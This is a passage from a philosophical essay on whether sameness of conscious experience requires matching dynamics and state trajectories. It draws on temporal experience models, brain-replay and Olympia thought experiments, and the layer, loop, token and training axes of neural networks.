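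In earlier work, Lee had argued that the idea that experience presents time through its own timing confuses content with vehicle. Phillips replies that one can claim two things are related without confusing them. He also holds that experience has its temporal structure because it takes in the structure of events, rather than the reverse. Others object that a representation of green need not be green, so a representation of succession need not be successive. Phillips answers that experience has no colour but obviously does occur in time, and that film, the medium most like it in this respect, usually shows events within a scene in the order they happen.

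These replies show that the naive view is coherent, but the argument from introspection is weak evidence for it. A person may judge that the experience of amber came first only because the amber light did. Phillips allows that we may be aware of our experience through the events we perceive, but then introspection gives no independent check on the experience's timing. *Diachronic Unity and Temporal Transparency* defends the coherence of views on which an experience's duration differs from the duration it presents, and argues that the introspective objection to them fails. In contrast, Rashbrook-Cooper argues that atomists cannot explain both why the things we perceive seem present and why we cannot distinguish the time of a perceptual experience from the apparent time of its object.

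Lee's appeal to the brain also has a weakness. To show that a succession in experience has no matching succession in the brain, a researcher must know which brain events produce the experience. The timing of events that only lead up to the experience or follow from it is not evidence for or against mirroring.

### From experience to the brain

Phillips's view compares an experience with its apparent objects, so even if it is right, it does not establish the mirroring premise, which is about the process underlying the experience. A theorist could connect the two by saying that an experience is identical to a process in the brain. *Material constitution, the neuroscience of consciousness, and the temporality of experience* (2015) supports part of this idea by arguing that brain states and phenomenal states must both be viewed as temporally extended events. If an experience and a brain process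 are one event, they start and end together, but it does not follow that each stage of the process corresponds to a stage of what the person experiences.

The cutaneous rabbit, an illusion in which a series of taps seems to hop up the arm, shows why stages matter. Geldard and Sherrick delivered five brief taps at each of three points in quick succession, first at the wrist, then 10 centimetres above it, then 20 centimetres above it. People felt the taps spread fairly evenly along the arm. When only the wrist taps occurred, people felt them all at the wrist. Later taps therefore affect whether the second tap seems to be at the wrist or slightly above it.

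Phillips uses the extensional model to explain this without delay or false memory. On his account, there is no fact about where the person feels the second tap at a given instant that is independent of their experience over the surrounding few hundred milliseconds. That longer experience differs between the two trials, so the experience at the instant can differ too.

This saves the naive view but weakens its support for comparing trajectories moment by moment. Just after the second tap, the person's brain activity up to that point may have been exactly the same in both trials, because the later taps have not yet occurred. On Phillips's account, the person's experience at that moment can still differ, so what someone experiences now would depend partly on what happens next. Many will find this hard to accept. Anyone who accepts it should compare whole stretches of about half a second, and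 should not assume that if two states match at one moment, the experiences match too.

### The same states in a different order

The disagreement between these views has consequences for two systems with equal static geometry and different trajectories. Take an invented pair of systems that hear tones and have the same three states:

| State | Tone heard as present | Tone heard as just past |
|---|---|---|
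| x | C | E |
| y | D | C |
| z | E | D |

Suppose the three distances between the states are all different, so the only mapping that preserves them pairs each state with itself. The first system runs x → y → z → x and hears a repeating melody, C–D–E. The second runs x → z → y → x, so its tones come in the order C–E–D. Each of the second system's states also misrepresents the past. In z, for example, D seems to have come just before E, but the previous tone was C.

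On the retentional model, every momentary experience in one system has an exact counterpart in the other. The second system's present tones do occur in the order C, E, but it never experiences C followed by E because no single state presents that succession. Its experiences come in a different order from the first system's, but no experience reflects the difference. A retentional theorist can therefore accept that equal geometry is enough to make each experience the same, provided the geometry includes the retentions.

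Lee's atomic view has the same result if one state is enough to produce a whole experience. If it takes several states, stretches of activity have to match, because the whole stretch would produce the experience. The order of its stages would not have to resemble the order the person hears.

The extensional theorist, by contrast, holds that equal static geometry does not guarantee the same experience. An experience that lasts for two states contains C and then D in the first system, but C and then E in the second, so the two experiences differ. The four-step argument works best when this model is combined with the claim that successive parts of the experience are successive parts of the process, though the rabbit illusion challenges that claim.

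On the Multiple Drafts model, we would look at what the systems can do with their contents. Both would answer D if asked in state z which tone came before E. If their answers and behaviour matched in every respect, Dennett and Kinsbourne would see no further fact about which succession each one experienced. But the systems would soon stop matching if they tried to sing along, because both would expect D after C and only the first would be right.

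### What a state leads to

A second argument for comparing dynamics does not need the mirroring premise. A pattern of activity may be an experience of D following C partly because of what it leads to. For example, the person can report that C came first, expects E next, and notices if a wrong note comes instead. If a state's consequences help determine which state it is, then y in the first system and y in the second are different mental states, even though their activity patterns match. The two systems' activity patterns would then share a geometry, but their experiences would not.

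This argument does not depend on "leads to" passing Kleiner and Ludwig's test. Transitions could help determine which experience a physical state produces without being part of what that experience is like. Similarly, a word's history helps determine its meaning, but people can understand the word without knowing its history.

The difficulty is deciding which consequences count. If all of them do, hardly any two people share an experience, because red makes one person think of roses and another of traffic lights. If only judgments of similarity count, the argument adds little to a comparison of similarity structures. A theorist would need a reason to choose something in between, such as what a state leads to within the same sensory system when no new input arrives. Consequences are also not enough to identify an experience, because we cannot tell from the transitions alone which state in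 the cycle is the experience of C.

Suppose someone hears C followed by D, and a second later a drug stops all the activity that would normally follow, including the usual reports and expectations. It would be odd to conclude that the person never heard D after C. What a state would have led to can therefore matter even if it leads to nothing, so the argument supports a requirement on the transition rule. It does not support step 4, because two systems with the same rule can start from different states, receive different inputs and follow different trajectories.

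Dennett and Kinsbourne might resist this conclusion if the interruption came much sooner. In an effect called metacontrast, people shown one brief stimulus and then quickly another report seeing only the second, yet they do much better than chance at guessing whether there were two. Dennett and Kinsbourne hold that there is no fact about whether these people saw the first stimulus and forgot it or never saw it. On their view, what actually happens in the first few hundred milliseconds afterward matters, because a content's later effects help settle whether it was conscious. But these effects can be the same in two systems whose trajectories differ.

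### Running ten times slower

Finally, suppose a system goes through the same states as a human brain, in the same order, but spends ten times as long in each. Its surroundings slow down by the same factor, so a two-second note lasts twenty seconds. The system follows the same path through state space at a tenth of the speed, which is a simple case of orbital equivalence.

Phillips points out that, on the naive view, if someone experiences an event as lasting two seconds, the experience itself must last two seconds. If experiences present durations in seconds, the slow system cannot have the human experience of a two-second note, because its experience lasts twenty. But Phillips doubts that we experience durations in seconds. If we experience only relative durations, such as one note lasting twice as long as another, then slowing everything equally leaves them unchanged, and the naive view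 allows the experiences to be the same. Retentional theorists hold that the duration a person experiences is part of the content of each momentary state, so on their view the speed makes no difference.

Kleiner and Ludwig's test makes the question about seconds more precise. They note that multiplying every distance in a quality space by a constant gives a new structure, and that we have to check separately whether anything in experience corresponds to it. For time, we would need an aspect of experience that changes when every duration becomes ten times as long. A twenty-second note ordinarily feels different from a two-second one, but more thoughts, breaths and heartbeats also fit into it. In the slow system, the note and all of these take ten times as long. At the end of the note, the system is in the same state as the human brain, and it would give the same report, ten times more slowly.

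A structuralist about experience would find it hard to accept that absolute duration makes a difference that no report could reveal. Uniform slowing preserves the similarities, order and relative durations of experiences, and changes only their relation to an outside clock, which is not an experience. The same conclusion follows from dynamical emergence theory, which labels each state with how long it lasts, only if those durations are relative.

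The result is different if the system slows down and the world does not. Dennett and Kinsbourne emphasise that a representation may have to meet a deadline. An accurate report of a missile launch, for example, is useless once nobody can act on it. A cricketer slowed tenfold would represent the ball too late to hit it, and his perception would also change. The 200 milliseconds between the flashes in colour phi would correspond to 20 milliseconds of ordinary processing, and people often cannot say which of two stimuli came first when they are less than about 50 milliseconds apart. An experimenter would probably have to leave two seconds between the flashes to produce the same illusion in him. Shown the same flashes as an ordinary observer, he would go through different states, so his experience would differ on the static criterion as well.

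The retentional and extensional models differ on the effect of uneven slowing. Suppose the first tone system stays in x ten times as long as before and goes through y and z at the usual speed. The states and their order are unchanged, so on the retentional model each momentary experience can stay the same. On the extensional model, C lasts longer relative to D and E, so the melody has a different rhythm. The two versions are still orbitally equivalent, so an extensionalist should reject orbital equivalence as a criterion of sameness. An extensionalist can accept, however, that a single change of speed for the whole system and its surroundings preserves sameness.

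## Whether the path taken or the rule behind it must match

A theorist who thinks dynamics matter can require two systems either to go through matching states in the same order or to share a transition rule. The rule also covers states that neither system ever enters.

Kleiner (2019), in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, distinguishes two sets of trajectories that let us state both demands exactly. The kinematically possible trajectories, K, are all the timed paths through a state space that meet basic mathematical requirements such as smoothness. The dynamically possible trajectories, D, are the members of K that the system's laws allow. For the ball in the bowl, a path on which the ball stays motionless halfway up the side is in K but not in D, because a ball released there rolls down.

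Let x be the trajectory that one system actually follows, y the trajectory of the other, and h a map that pairs their states. The path view requires only that

h(x(t)) = y(t) at every moment t of the experience.

The rule view also requires h to map D₁, the first system's set, onto D₂, the second system's set, so that every trajectory open to one system corresponds to a trajectory open to the other. It keeps the condition on x and y because two systems can share a rule and still be doing different things, as when one of two matching brains is asleep. A structuralist about experience also requires h to preserve distances.

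### Replaying a brain

*Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2022) describes a thought experiment that keeps the path of neural activity but removes the rule behind it. A participant presses a button when she consciously sees a green light, while equipment records every action potential (the electrical pulse by which a neuron signals) in her brain. A controller then plays the recording back into the same neurons by voltage clamp, which injects whatever current will hold a neuron at a chosen voltage. Signals from other neurons no longer affect when a neuron fires, but all her neurons fire as they did before, and her finger presses the button again. The question is whether she sees green during the playback.

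In the original run, the next state depends on the present state and the input, x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)). In the replay, x(t+1) = r(t+1), where r is the recording, so the present state has no influence on the next one. If neuron a made neuron b fire in the original run, the controller makes both fire in the replay.

Anyone who answers yes faces two further steps. In the first, light blocks the receptors at every synapse, so no neuron can affect another. The firing stays the same because the controller was already overriding those signals. In the second, surgeons cut out the visual cortex, keep it alive and move it away while the replay continues. They repeat the cuts until single neurons are scattered over a wide area, each firing on schedule. Gidon and colleagues argue that someone who accepts the first replay has little reason to refuse the later steps, and so must accept that a scattered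 brain can be conscious.

They then ask at which step the experience would stop under various theories. Under integrated information theory, it stops at the first replay, because the theory ties consciousness to all the ways neurons could affect one another. Under theories that identify consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field, it may stop at the surgery, which changes the field. Many other theories, including the theory that consciousness is the broadcasting of information across the brain, don't rule out experience at any step, because they describe a pattern of activity without specifying whether the neurons have to produce it themselves.

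Gidon and colleagues also point out that a replay of the heart's activity would still pump blood, even if the heart's cells no longer drove one another. This doesn't settle whether a replay of brain activity would produce experience, because the heart pumps blood whatever makes the muscle contract, while experience may depend on what makes the neurons fire. The participant's button press is no evidence either, because the controller causes it. Gidon and colleagues suggest that visual implants, which stimulate only part of the brain, may give some clues. If neurons must affect one another for a person to see, driving an increasingly large area of visual cortex could eventually make vision worse.

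### Olympia

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, raises the issue for computers. His example is a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape and changes its internal state according to a table. The machine, called Klara, runs a program that is supposed to produce a toothache. Its tape is a row of water troughs, where full means 1 and empty means 0. Maudlin rearranges the troughs in the order Klara visits them on one particular run. If it visits the same trough twice, he adds a second one and joins the two with a pipe. A simple arm moving along the row can then fill and empty the right troughs without checking what is in them.

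The arm can only repeat that run, so it would carry on even if a trough were full when it should have been empty. Maudlin therefore puts a float in each trough and chains it to a copy of Klara. A block of wood holds the copy in the state Klara would have reached at that point. If the water level is wrong, the float moves, the chain pulls out the block, and the copy takes over. The whole device, Olympia, responds correctly to any tape and therefore runs Klara's program. On the original tape, though, no float moves and every copy stays still.

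Maudlin's argument goes as follows:

1. Sufficiency: any machine that runs the right program on the right tape has the toothache during the run.
2. Necessity: a system has the toothache only if it is performing a nontrivial computation.
3. Supervenience: two systems engaged in exactly the same physical activity over a period have the same experience, if any, over that period.
4. With the copies attached, Olympia runs the program and so, by sufficiency, has the toothache.
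5. Without the copies, the arm does the same thing whatever the tape contains. This is not a nontrivial computation, so by necessity there is no toothache.
6. The physical activity is the same with and without the copies, so by supervenience the experience is the same. This contradicts steps 4 and 5.

Maudlin keeps supervenience and concludes that running a program is not sufficient for experience, though it may still be necessary.

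Maudlin also considers much smaller changes, since a critic could say that attaching so much machinery must change the physical activity. Suppose we hang a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy, touching nothing. The copies would jam if they were released, so Olympia no longer runs the program, but everything that happens during the run is the same. Or suppose the chains slowly rust. On the first run when they are too weak to pull out the blocks, the toothache should vanish, although nothing else has changed. Maudlin applies the same point to brains. Suppose two recordings of a brain match neuron for neuron, but between them someone has cut a synapse that played no part in the activity. A theorist who treats unused connections as essential has to allow that the person may have been conscious only the first time.

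Maudlin does not accept the path view either. He discusses an earlier story by Arnold Zuboff, on which the replay experiment is modeled, and argues that scattered neurons no longer share the brain's pattern of activity because they do not affect one another. His view that active causal connections matter suggests a third position, the causal view, on which the path must match and the same causal connections must produce it.

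### A device that does nothing

A computer simulation separates the causal view from the rule view. In *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) modelled five visual neurons and two input nodes. Green light switched on both nodes and made all five neurons fire, while red or blue light switched on only one node and made only one neuron fire.

They recorded the response to green, then added a clamp that monitored each neuron and injected current only if its voltage differed from the recording. When they showed green again, the clamp injected nothing, and the neurons drove one another as usual. When they showed red, the clamp supplied the missing input and all five neurons fired. The clamp therefore removed every alternative response without changing the response to green.

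| Case | Same path | Original causal connections active | Alternative responses intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary brain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full replay | Yes | No | No |
| Clamp that injects no current | Yes | Yes | No |
| Olympia with copies attached | Yes, as Maudlin labels the states | No | Yes |

The path view counts all four cases as the same. The causal view excludes the full replay and Olympia, while the rule view excludes the full replay and the clamp.

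Gidon and colleagues see the clamp as a paradox for anyone who thinks computation produces consciousness, because switching on a device that does nothing would change or end an experience. Proponents of integrated information theory accept this result.

### A cheap sequence and an expensive rule

The main reason for requiring the rule to match comes from an argument Hilary Putnam published in 1988, which Chalmers (1996) sets out and criticises in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a finite number of states and a table of transitions between them. Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B. A rock's history from 12:00 to 12:07 can be divided into seven one-minute stages. Outside influences keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. If A stands for whatever states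 the rock is in during the odd-numbered minutes, and B for its states during the even-numbered ones, the rock goes through ABABABA. The same method works for any automaton without input, so if going through the right sequence of states were enough for a mind, rocks would have minds.

*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) uses an example from Alan Turing that shows what the trick leaves out. A wheel clicks through three positions, one each second, unless someone applies a brake.

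| Present position | Next position, brake off | Next position, brake on |
|---|---|---|
| P | Q | P |
| Q | R | Q |
| R | P | R |

With the brake off, the wheel runs P, Q, R, P, Q, R. A car's milometer counting from 1 to 6 matches this sequence if we label 1 and 4 as P, 2 and 5 as Q, and 3 and 6 as R. If someone had applied the brake when the wheel reached R, the wheel would have stayed there, but the milometer would have moved on to 4, which we labelled P. Relabelling 4 as R would match the braked run but not the free one, so no labelling of the six readings works for both. The free run uses only three of the six entries in the table. Each of the other three could be P, Q or R, so 27 different rules fit the same run.

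Chalmers replies to Putnam that a system implements an automaton only if every entry in the table holds as a reliable conditional. For example, if the system were in a state labelled R with the brake on, it would go to a state labelled R, however it had reached the first state. This is the equation for a semi-conjugacy, plus the requirement that the transitions be lawful. Putnam's rock fails because slightly different surroundings could have sent it into a different state, and because nothing in the rock corresponds to the unused entries. Chalmers writes that a videotape of his life could go through the same sequence of states as he does without being a cognitive system. He defends the view that the right causal organisation, including these conditionals, is enough for a mind.

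But some rules are also easy to satisfy. Chalmers concedes that a reliable clock, together with a dial that stays where it is set, implements every automaton without input. A device that records all its inputs can implement the wheel's table if we label the list "off, off" as R, "off, off, off" as P, "off, off, on" as R, and so on. Covering every possible list of up to five inputs takes 63 states, and each further step roughly doubles that number, whereas the milometer needed only six readings for a single run. Chalmers therefore requires an automaton whose states have many parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and its next value must depend on the other parts in the specified way. Very few systems satisfy such a complex rule, though a network of neurons can.

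A structuralist can exclude the rock and the milometer without mentioning transitions. The milometer's labelling assigns readings 1 and 4 to the same position and reading 2 to a different one, although 2 is nearer to 1. Olympia's labelling also ignores distance, since the arm can be in the same machine state over troughs that are far apart. Putnam's argument therefore defeats a path view that allows any labelling, but not one that requires distances to match. The replay is a better test for structuralists because it uses the original neurons, so the states and distances along the path are unchanged.

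### Deleting unused branches

Bishop argues that transitions that never happen cannot affect present experience. He imagines a robot running a program that is supposed to give it experiences. The robot looks at a red square and repeatedly reports its colour. Engineers delete the branches the program never uses on this input, one at a time, until only a fixed sequence is left. (For the free-running wheel, they would delete the three entries for the brake.) If the robot sees bright red before the deletions and nothing after them, some deletion must have altered its experience, although it was not using the deleted branch. Bishop finds this implausible. He concludes that if running the program produced experience, a rock that goes through the same sequence would have it too. He takes this as a reason to reject functionalism, the view that mental states depend on functional organisation alone.

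The conclusion about rocks does not follow from the deletions. After the last deletion, the robot's circuits still produce each state from the one before. Bishop extends the argument from the robot to the rock by assuming that the hardware is irrelevant and then using Putnam's labelling. Someone who holds the causal view can accept that the robot's experience survives every deletion and still deny that the rock has any experience.

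Chalmers objected that the final robot is no longer sensitive to its input. Bishop answers with a robot whose camera is disconnected from the memory that holds the current image, so the memory always contains a red square. The robot reports red whatever is in front of it, but its program runs as usual, and Bishop thinks its experience should be unchanged, like a hallucination of red.

The robot in this example keeps the sensitivity that matters, because it would still respond differently if the contents of its memory changed. In Kleiner's terms, the damage fixes an input, which is part of the background, while Bishop's deletions change the laws and therefore D. Chalmers makes a similar point about people who are blind, deaf and paralysed. Their internal states would still change in the right ways if something stimulated the optic nerve or the visual cortex.

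A defender of the rule view can also reject Maudlin's supervenience premise. A connection is a physical part of the system even when no signal passes through it, so experience could depend on the system's whole physical state and not just on its activity. A glass is fragile because of the bonds in it, even if nobody ever drops it. Maudlin would reply that fragility is a disposition, while a toothache is an event that is complete when it happens. He allows that intelligence, more plausibly than experience, depends on what a system would do. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, instead defends the computational theory by arguing that Maudlin misconceives the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computations.

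### The colours a network cannot produce

Structuralists have their own reason to care about states that a system could produce but is not producing. They hold that the relation of red to orange helps determine what red is like, even when nobody is seeing orange. If that relation holds only because the system could produce the state for orange, then experience does not supervene on present activity.

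In the five-neuron network, let 1 stand for a neuron that fires and 0 for one that does not. Green light produces (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), red produces (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and blue produces (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Green is at a distance of 2 from both red and blue, and red and blue are 1.41 apart. With the clamp on, all three lights produce (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), so every distance is zero, and an experimenter who ran representational similarity analysis would find no colour space. Even a comparison of static geometry therefore depends on how a system would respond to stimuli it is not receiving.

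A structuralist can avoid this result by taking the related states from K. The clamp then makes no difference, because the pattern for green is at a distance of 2 from the pattern for red whether or not the network can still produce the latter. But K depends on which variables the theorist uses, and it would give the same structure to any network of five neurons, however they were connected. Fekete and colleagues' trajectory spaces use D instead, since they need gaps where the system cannot go. D also fits better with how researchers build these spaces, which is by presenting stimuli to a system that is free to respond.

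If D fixes the structure, small changes to the rule need not have large effects. The cut synapse in Maudlin's example removes or alters a few possible trajectories, so it should change the structure of experience slightly, not end consciousness. Tolerating small changes makes the rule view more realistic, because learning constantly changes the brain's connections and no two brains have exactly the same D. The clamp remains the hardest case for this view because it removes almost every alternative trajectory at once without affecting what the neurons do. A structuralist who relies on D has to accept that the clamp changes the experience.

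### What recordings can show about the rule

Recordings sample trajectories, so they give more direct evidence about whether paths match than about whether rules do. A recording of the full replay would be identical to a recording of the original run, so every measure that compares recordings, including DSA, would give a perfect match. DSA does fit a rule to each recording, but the rule it fitted to the replay would no longer be operating in the replayed brain.

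Random variation between trials distinguishes the three decision networks whose average paths coincide, but it would not distinguish a replay of many recorded trials from the original system. The recordings would include this variation, so disturbances would seem to grow and fade as they did originally. Noise is therefore evidence about a system's rule only if a disturbance to the system's state affects its later states.

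A new disturbance can reveal whether a system is following a rule or replaying a recorded path. Suppose a system keeps nine-tenths of its state at each step, and an experimenter raises the state by 0.1. One step later, the state is still 0.09 higher than it would have been. If a controller is setting each state from a recording, the increase has no effect on the next state. Changing the input can also reveal the difference, as when Gidon and colleagues showed red light to the clamped network and all five neurons fired.

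Each intervention tests the rule only in the states it reaches. Applying the brake once at each of P, Q and R would show which of the 27 rules the wheel follows, assuming it behaves the same way each time. A network of 100 on-or-off units has about 10³⁰ states, too many to test one by one. Researchers can know an artificial network's exact rule from its weights, but for a brain they have to extrapolate from the states they have tested to the rest.

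## What counts as the passage of time in an artificial network

Researchers can order an artificial network's states in several ways. In a language model, they can follow the states through the dozens of layers the model uses to choose one word, from one word to the next, or across rounds of training. DSA can run on any of these series, and two networks may match on one series but differ on another.

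### Steps of a recurrent network

In a recurrent network, the state is the activity of all the units. The weights stay fixed after training, so the same rule, x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), applies at every step, where x(t) is the state and u(t) is the new input. Most of the networks that researchers have compared using DSA are recurrent.

Even here, researchers choose the size of a step. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) applies DSA to models trained on 12 tasks, using one state per input frame. The researchers padded every trial to six frames, so each of the 960 trials has only five transitions, and every delay in the embedding uses up one. The series also omits whatever a model computes between frames.

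### Layers of a transformer

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer computes a correction and adds it to the vector:

h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + F_ℓ(h(ℓ), vectors of earlier tokens).

Each layer adds to the same vector, called the residual stream, so researchers can treat the layers as successive moments in that vector's history. No new input arrives after the first layer, but each layer also draws on the vectors of earlier tokens through attention. The complete state is therefore the set of vectors for all the tokens. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) follows only the last token's vector, and acknowledges that whole sequences still need study.

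The rule also changes at every step because each layer has its own weights, which limits what the usual tools can show. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) computes each layer's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a tiny change in the layer's input vector alters its output vector. About 98 per cent of the eigenvalues come in complex pairs, which the paper interprets as rotation at every depth. However, a matrix of random numbers the same size as the Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models studied, would have about 99 per cent complex eigenvalues, so the figure alone does not show that training produced the rotation. Eigenvalues also describe what happens when the same matrix is applied repeatedly, but an ordinary transformer uses each layer only once.

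Simpler measures avoid this problem. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) defines velocity as the size of the change from one layer to the next, and curvature as how sharply the direction of change turns. These measures help classify a model's answers as correct or incorrect, so they carry information about the answer, though the model itself may not use that information.

### Loops through the same block

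Looped transformers apply one block of layers many times before producing a token. This restores a single rule, z(t+1) = F(z(t); h), where z(t) is the state after t loops and h is the input. No new input arrives between loops, but many designs supply the original input again each time.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped models on 256 school mathematics problems and measured how far each state was from the state after 128 loops. Three models settled quickly, while the fourth, Ouro, kept drifting. Supplying the input again seems to help. Untrained 12-layer models without it were all unstable, while those with it were stable under most methods of normalising the vectors (keeping their size under control), though not under Ouro's.

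A model whose state has settled from loop to loop can still change state from layer to layer. For example, a block might have two layers, x → 0.5x + 3 and x → 0.5x − 3. A state of −2 becomes 2 after the first layer and −2 again after the second. Sampling once per loop therefore shows a fixed point, while sampling once per layer shows a cycle of two states. Blayney and colleagues found such cycles in the models that settled.

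In other looped models, the internal state for some tokens keeps changing from one loop to the next. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) reports that some tokens' states settle, some drift and some trace orbits, and that the patterns are similar from different starting states. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) points out that an orbit may be part of the computation or a slowly fading leftover after the rest has finished. Two models could therefore have matching orbits that make no difference to their answers.

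The same task can also lead to different dynamics. Kim (2026), in *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, trained small networks to decide whether a number was positive or negative. In some trials the number disappeared partway through, so the networks had to remember their decision. They could do this with a stable state for each answer. Kim then gradually strengthened the evidence for one answer and tracked the stable state for the other.

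Ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights all answered every test correctly. In five, the state for the wrong answer merged with an unstable state and both disappeared. In one, it survived but became unstable, and nearby states circled around it about once every 42 loops. In another, it stayed stable throughout, and the remaining three had only one stable state from the start. The difference affects how long the networks take. In the five where the wrong-answer state disappeared, the share of problems still unsolved after N loops falls as 1/N², so doubling the number of loops leaves a quarter as many unsolved. Kim found no such law for the circling network. These networks had states of only 16 numbers, and nobody has shown that large models vary in the same way.

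### Generated tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of its input. For each token, every layer computes a key, which affects how much later tokens draw on it, and a value, which is what they take from it. The model stores these keys and values instead of recomputing them. Its state is the stored keys and values plus the latest token, so it grows with the text. The same weights process every token, so the same rule updates the state at each step. The model usually chooses the next token itself, and that choice may depend on a random draw, but a user or another program can also add text.

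Many studies use a simpler state, the vector of the newest token at one layer. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, call its path from token to token "horizontal" and the path of a single token's vector through the layers "vertical". They slightly disturbed the vectors that represent a prompt, then let a small language model write without random sampling. In most pairs, the disturbed and undisturbed runs chose the same tokens at first, and the distance between their newest vectors sometimes shrank. Once the runs chose different tokens, their vectors quickly moved apart. The texts were identical until then, so the disturbance must have survived in the stored keys and values, which means the newest vector is not a complete state.

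Along the vertical path, a disturbance grew over the first few layers, levelled off, and shrank in the last ones. So whether this model amplifies or damps small differences depends on the axis. Jaca and colleagues describe the horizontal behaviour as chaotic, but they report that exponential growth, the usual sign of chaos, generally fits the curves poorly.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, compared positions with changes of position. They wrote 30 logical arguments of 8 to 16 steps and reworded each for different topics and in four languages, which gave 2,430 texts. They ran each text through a model and averaged its final-layer vectors over each step to get a position. Velocity was the difference between successive positions, and curvature was 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle through three successive positions. The table gives average similarities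 for Qwen3 0.6B, where 1 is a perfect match.

| | Same logic | Same topic | Same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Velocity | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Curvature | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Position, steps shuffled | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| Velocity, steps shuffled | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Curvature, steps shuffled | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Texts in the same language lie close together, while texts with the same logic change in similar ways. The pattern held in five other models. Zhou and colleagues conclude that logic governs the velocity of the model's path.

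The evidence for that is weaker than it looks in the table. If every vector is the sum of a part for the language, which stays constant throughout a text, and a part for the step, then subtracting one vector from the next removes the constant part. But subtracting the text's average vector from every step also removes it, without using the order of the steps. To show that velocity adds anything, Zhou and colleagues would need to compare positions after removing the averages. The shuffling test has a similar weakness. If they shuffled each text separately, step 3 of one text would no longer correspond to step 3 of another, and velocities would fail to match even if the model ignored order. Applying the same shuffle to every version of an argument would be a better test.

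Two studies follow models as they write out their reasoning. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) finds that the paths of correct and incorrect reasoning diverge late, and that nudging the state back can correct some errors. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) tests whether a learned formula can predict the final state from an early one without running through the intermediate states. Even if it can, the model itself may still need to pass through those states to reach the final one.

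### Updates during training

During training, the state is the full set of weights, plus any running averages that the training algorithm keeps. The rule is the learning rule, which specifies how the weights change in response to examples. Each update usually uses new examples, but the rule stays the same as long as settings such as the learning rate do.

Ostrow and colleagues applied DSA to training to see whether it could identify the learning rule. They expected it to group networks that learned by the same rule, even if random starting weights had sent them along different paths. They first tested this on summary statistics of the weights and activity of image-recognition networks that other researchers had trained with four learning rules. They fitted 50 matrices for each rule, each to a random selection of training runs, and a simple classifier identified the rule from the DSA distances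 with 88.5 per cent accuracy. Chance was 25 per cent, and a linear classifier in the original study had reached about 55 per cent. However, matrices for the same rule may have shared some training runs, which would make them easier to group.

The second test used small three-layer networks, with one matrix per network covering its 1,000 rounds of training. The four learning rules were gradient descent, Hebbian learning (which strengthens connections between units that are active together) and two versions of feedback alignment, which sends errors back through random connections. DSA grouped the two versions of feedback alignment together. After Ostrow and colleagues merged them into one class, accuracy was 89 per cent. Always guessing the merged class would have scored 50 per cent.

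In both tests, a "moment" was a stage of training that could contain a huge number of separate computations. DSA still found a regularity, because it needs only an ordered, evenly spaced series. A good DSA result is therefore no evidence that the chosen series is the one in which a system thinks or experiences anything.

### Three models on a clock face

Suppose three models each have three layers and a state that is one of the twelve hours on a clock face. Each model reads an hour, its layers move the state, and it writes an hour that it then reads as its next token. Model A's layers each move the state one hour forward. Model B's first layer moves it five hours forward, and its other two each move it one hour back. Both models write the hour they reach. Model C has the same layers as A but writes the hour after the one it reaches.

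| Model | From layer to layer, starting at 12 | From token to token |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 1, 2, 3 | 12, 3, 6, 9, 12 |
| B | 12, 5, 4, 3 | 12, 3, 6, 9, 12 |
| C | 12, 1, 2, 3 | 12, 4, 8, 12 |

A and B follow the same rule through the same states from token to token, so they are equivalent under even the strictest test, a distance-preserving conjugacy. They differ from layer to layer, where A moves steadily while B overshoots and comes back. A and C match from layer to layer, but they are not conjugate from token to token because A's cycle has four states and C's has three.

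*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) describes a real pair of models similar to A and B. Both had to follow eight links from a starting point on a graph. One had eight loops to do this, while the other had only six and advanced at an uneven speed. They could reach the same answer in different ways.

A comparison across layers also needs a stricter version of conjugacy, in which one relabelling of the states serves for every layer. If the analyst may relabel the states differently after each layer, A and B match there too. The analyst can keep the starting hour unchanged, then add four to A's state after the first layer, two after the second and nothing after the third. This turns A's path 12, 1, 2, 3 into B's path 12, 5, 4, 3, and the same relabellings work from any starting hour. They also preserve distances, since each one rotates the whole clock face. More generally, any two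 stacks with the same number of layers and the same vector size match in this way if every layer is continuous and has a continuous inverse, so the looser comparison has no content. Under the stricter version A and B don't match, because no single relabelling turns A's layers into B's.

DSA uses one relabelling, but it also fits one rule to all the steps. A crude version would describe each model's layers by their average movement, which is one hour forward for both A and B, so it would not distinguish them.

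### Which axis could matter for experience

A structuralist who compares dynamics has to say which of these series could be the succession of a machine's experiences, if it has any. (Some theorists deny that digital computers have states of their own at all, but the question remains for anyone who disagrees.)

Ordinary layers with different weights can satisfy the requirement of a single rule if we include the layer's number in the state, so that (h, ℓ) leads to (h + F_ℓ(h), ℓ+1). The same rule then applies at every step, using the layer number to select the weights. Whether a network meets the requirement therefore depends on what counts as part of the state, which is the sort of choice that structuralists did not want to leave to the analyst.

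Physical order is a better candidate for anyone who thinks that the order of experience mirrors the order of the underlying process. When a model writes, physical order combines the layer and token axes, because the model runs through all the layers for one token before starting on the next. By this criterion, A and B differ even though they write the same text.
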